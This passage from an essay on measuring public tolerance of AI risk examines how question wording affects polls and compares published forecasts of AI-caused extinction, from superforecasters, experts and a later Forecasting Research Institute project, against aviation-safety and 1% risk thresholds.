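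The rule has a weakness in political disputes because each additional wording can remove a ranking but never add one. A company that disliked the verdict "too risky" could commission polls until it found a wording that reversed the answer. Bernheim and Rangel allow planners to exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions, and they want the reasons stated openly. But someone then has to decide which wordings confuse people, which brings back much of Sunstein's problem with blunders.

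They also wrote the rule for one person. Applying it to a public is harder, because a majority under every wording doesn't guarantee that any majority holds its view under every wording. Suppose 60% refuse a risk under one wording and 60% under another. As few as 60 + 60 − 100 = 20% may refuse under both. With *k* wordings and *m*% refusing under each, the share who refuse every time is at least

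100 − *k*(100 − *m*)

To be sure that a majority of people would give the same answer under every wording, a pollster needs more than 75% to give it under each of two wordings, or more than 87.5% under each of four. Researchers usually give each wording to different people, so they can't directly observe how many would answer consistently.

Some of the results on AI are large enough to pass this test. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans put safety first, and in Quinnipiac's, 86% did. If both polls represent the same public, at least 59% would have put safety first in both, apart from sampling error. This is good evidence that people generally prioritize safety, but neither poll included a question about how much risk they would accept.

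### Is AI too risky under every estimate?

Some stated limits can be compared with forecasts in the same way. The survey Noetel describes provides two such limits, the safety of aviation and the 1% risk that half of Australians refused. On the loosest plausible reading, the aviation answer allows a risk of 1 in 1,520, or about 0.066%, over 75 years. A forecast above that level exceeds the aviation limit on every plausible reading.

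The best-known forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which ended before ChatGPT was released. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a later project in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had 22 participants, split into a group concerned about AI and a sceptical group, and each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%.

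| Forecast for 2100 | Probability | Above the loosest aviation limit? | Above 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, sceptics in the later project | 0.1% | Yes | No |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.38% | Yes | No |
| Extinction from AI, college graduates answering in percentages | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, superforecasters in 2022 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
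| Extinction from AI, experts in 2022 | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, experts in 2022 | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction from AI, concerned group in the later project | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction from any cause, members of the public answering in odds | 1 in 15 million | No | No |

By the aviation standard, AI is too risky on every forecast from experts, superforecasters and even the sceptics. The sceptics' figure is only about 1.5 times the loosest limit, but roughly 700 times the limit based on the average person's share of air deaths. The exception is the public's estimate when asked for odds, which is far below most versions of the standard. An advocate could reasonably set that estimate aside because lay respondents have no special knowledge of how dangerous AI is. But she couldn't then treat the 2% the public gives when asked for a percentage as independent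 support. Karger himself says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the published figures may be too high or too low.

With a limit of 1%, the conclusion is less secure and depends on what "catastrophe" means. The superforecasters' 2% estimate for the death of at least a tenth of humanity exceeds the limit, but their 0.38% estimate for extinction doesn't. The extinction estimate is now four years old, and it would exceed the limit if it rose by a factor of only about 2.6. In the newest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 10%. But their question had no deadline and included outcomes similar to extinction, so the result doesn't show how the superforecasters would answer today.

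More information may not settle the matter soon. When the concerned and sceptical groups considered which events before 2030 would change their minds, the most useful question could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between them. They agreed much more closely about the next 1,000 years, over which the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Such outcomes included extinction, as well as the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in well-being. Both estimates for that period are far above 1%, so the choice of 2100 as the end date matters as much as the choice of forecaster.

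Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, a planner could not treat the two Australian answers as answers to different wordings of one question, because only the question about a 1% risk seems to have offered benefits in return. For an AI system that offers little, the aviation answer applies, and even the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% is too high. For a system that offers the enormous benefits described in the 1% question, a planner could say that at least half of Australians would refuse it only if the estimated risk were above 1%.
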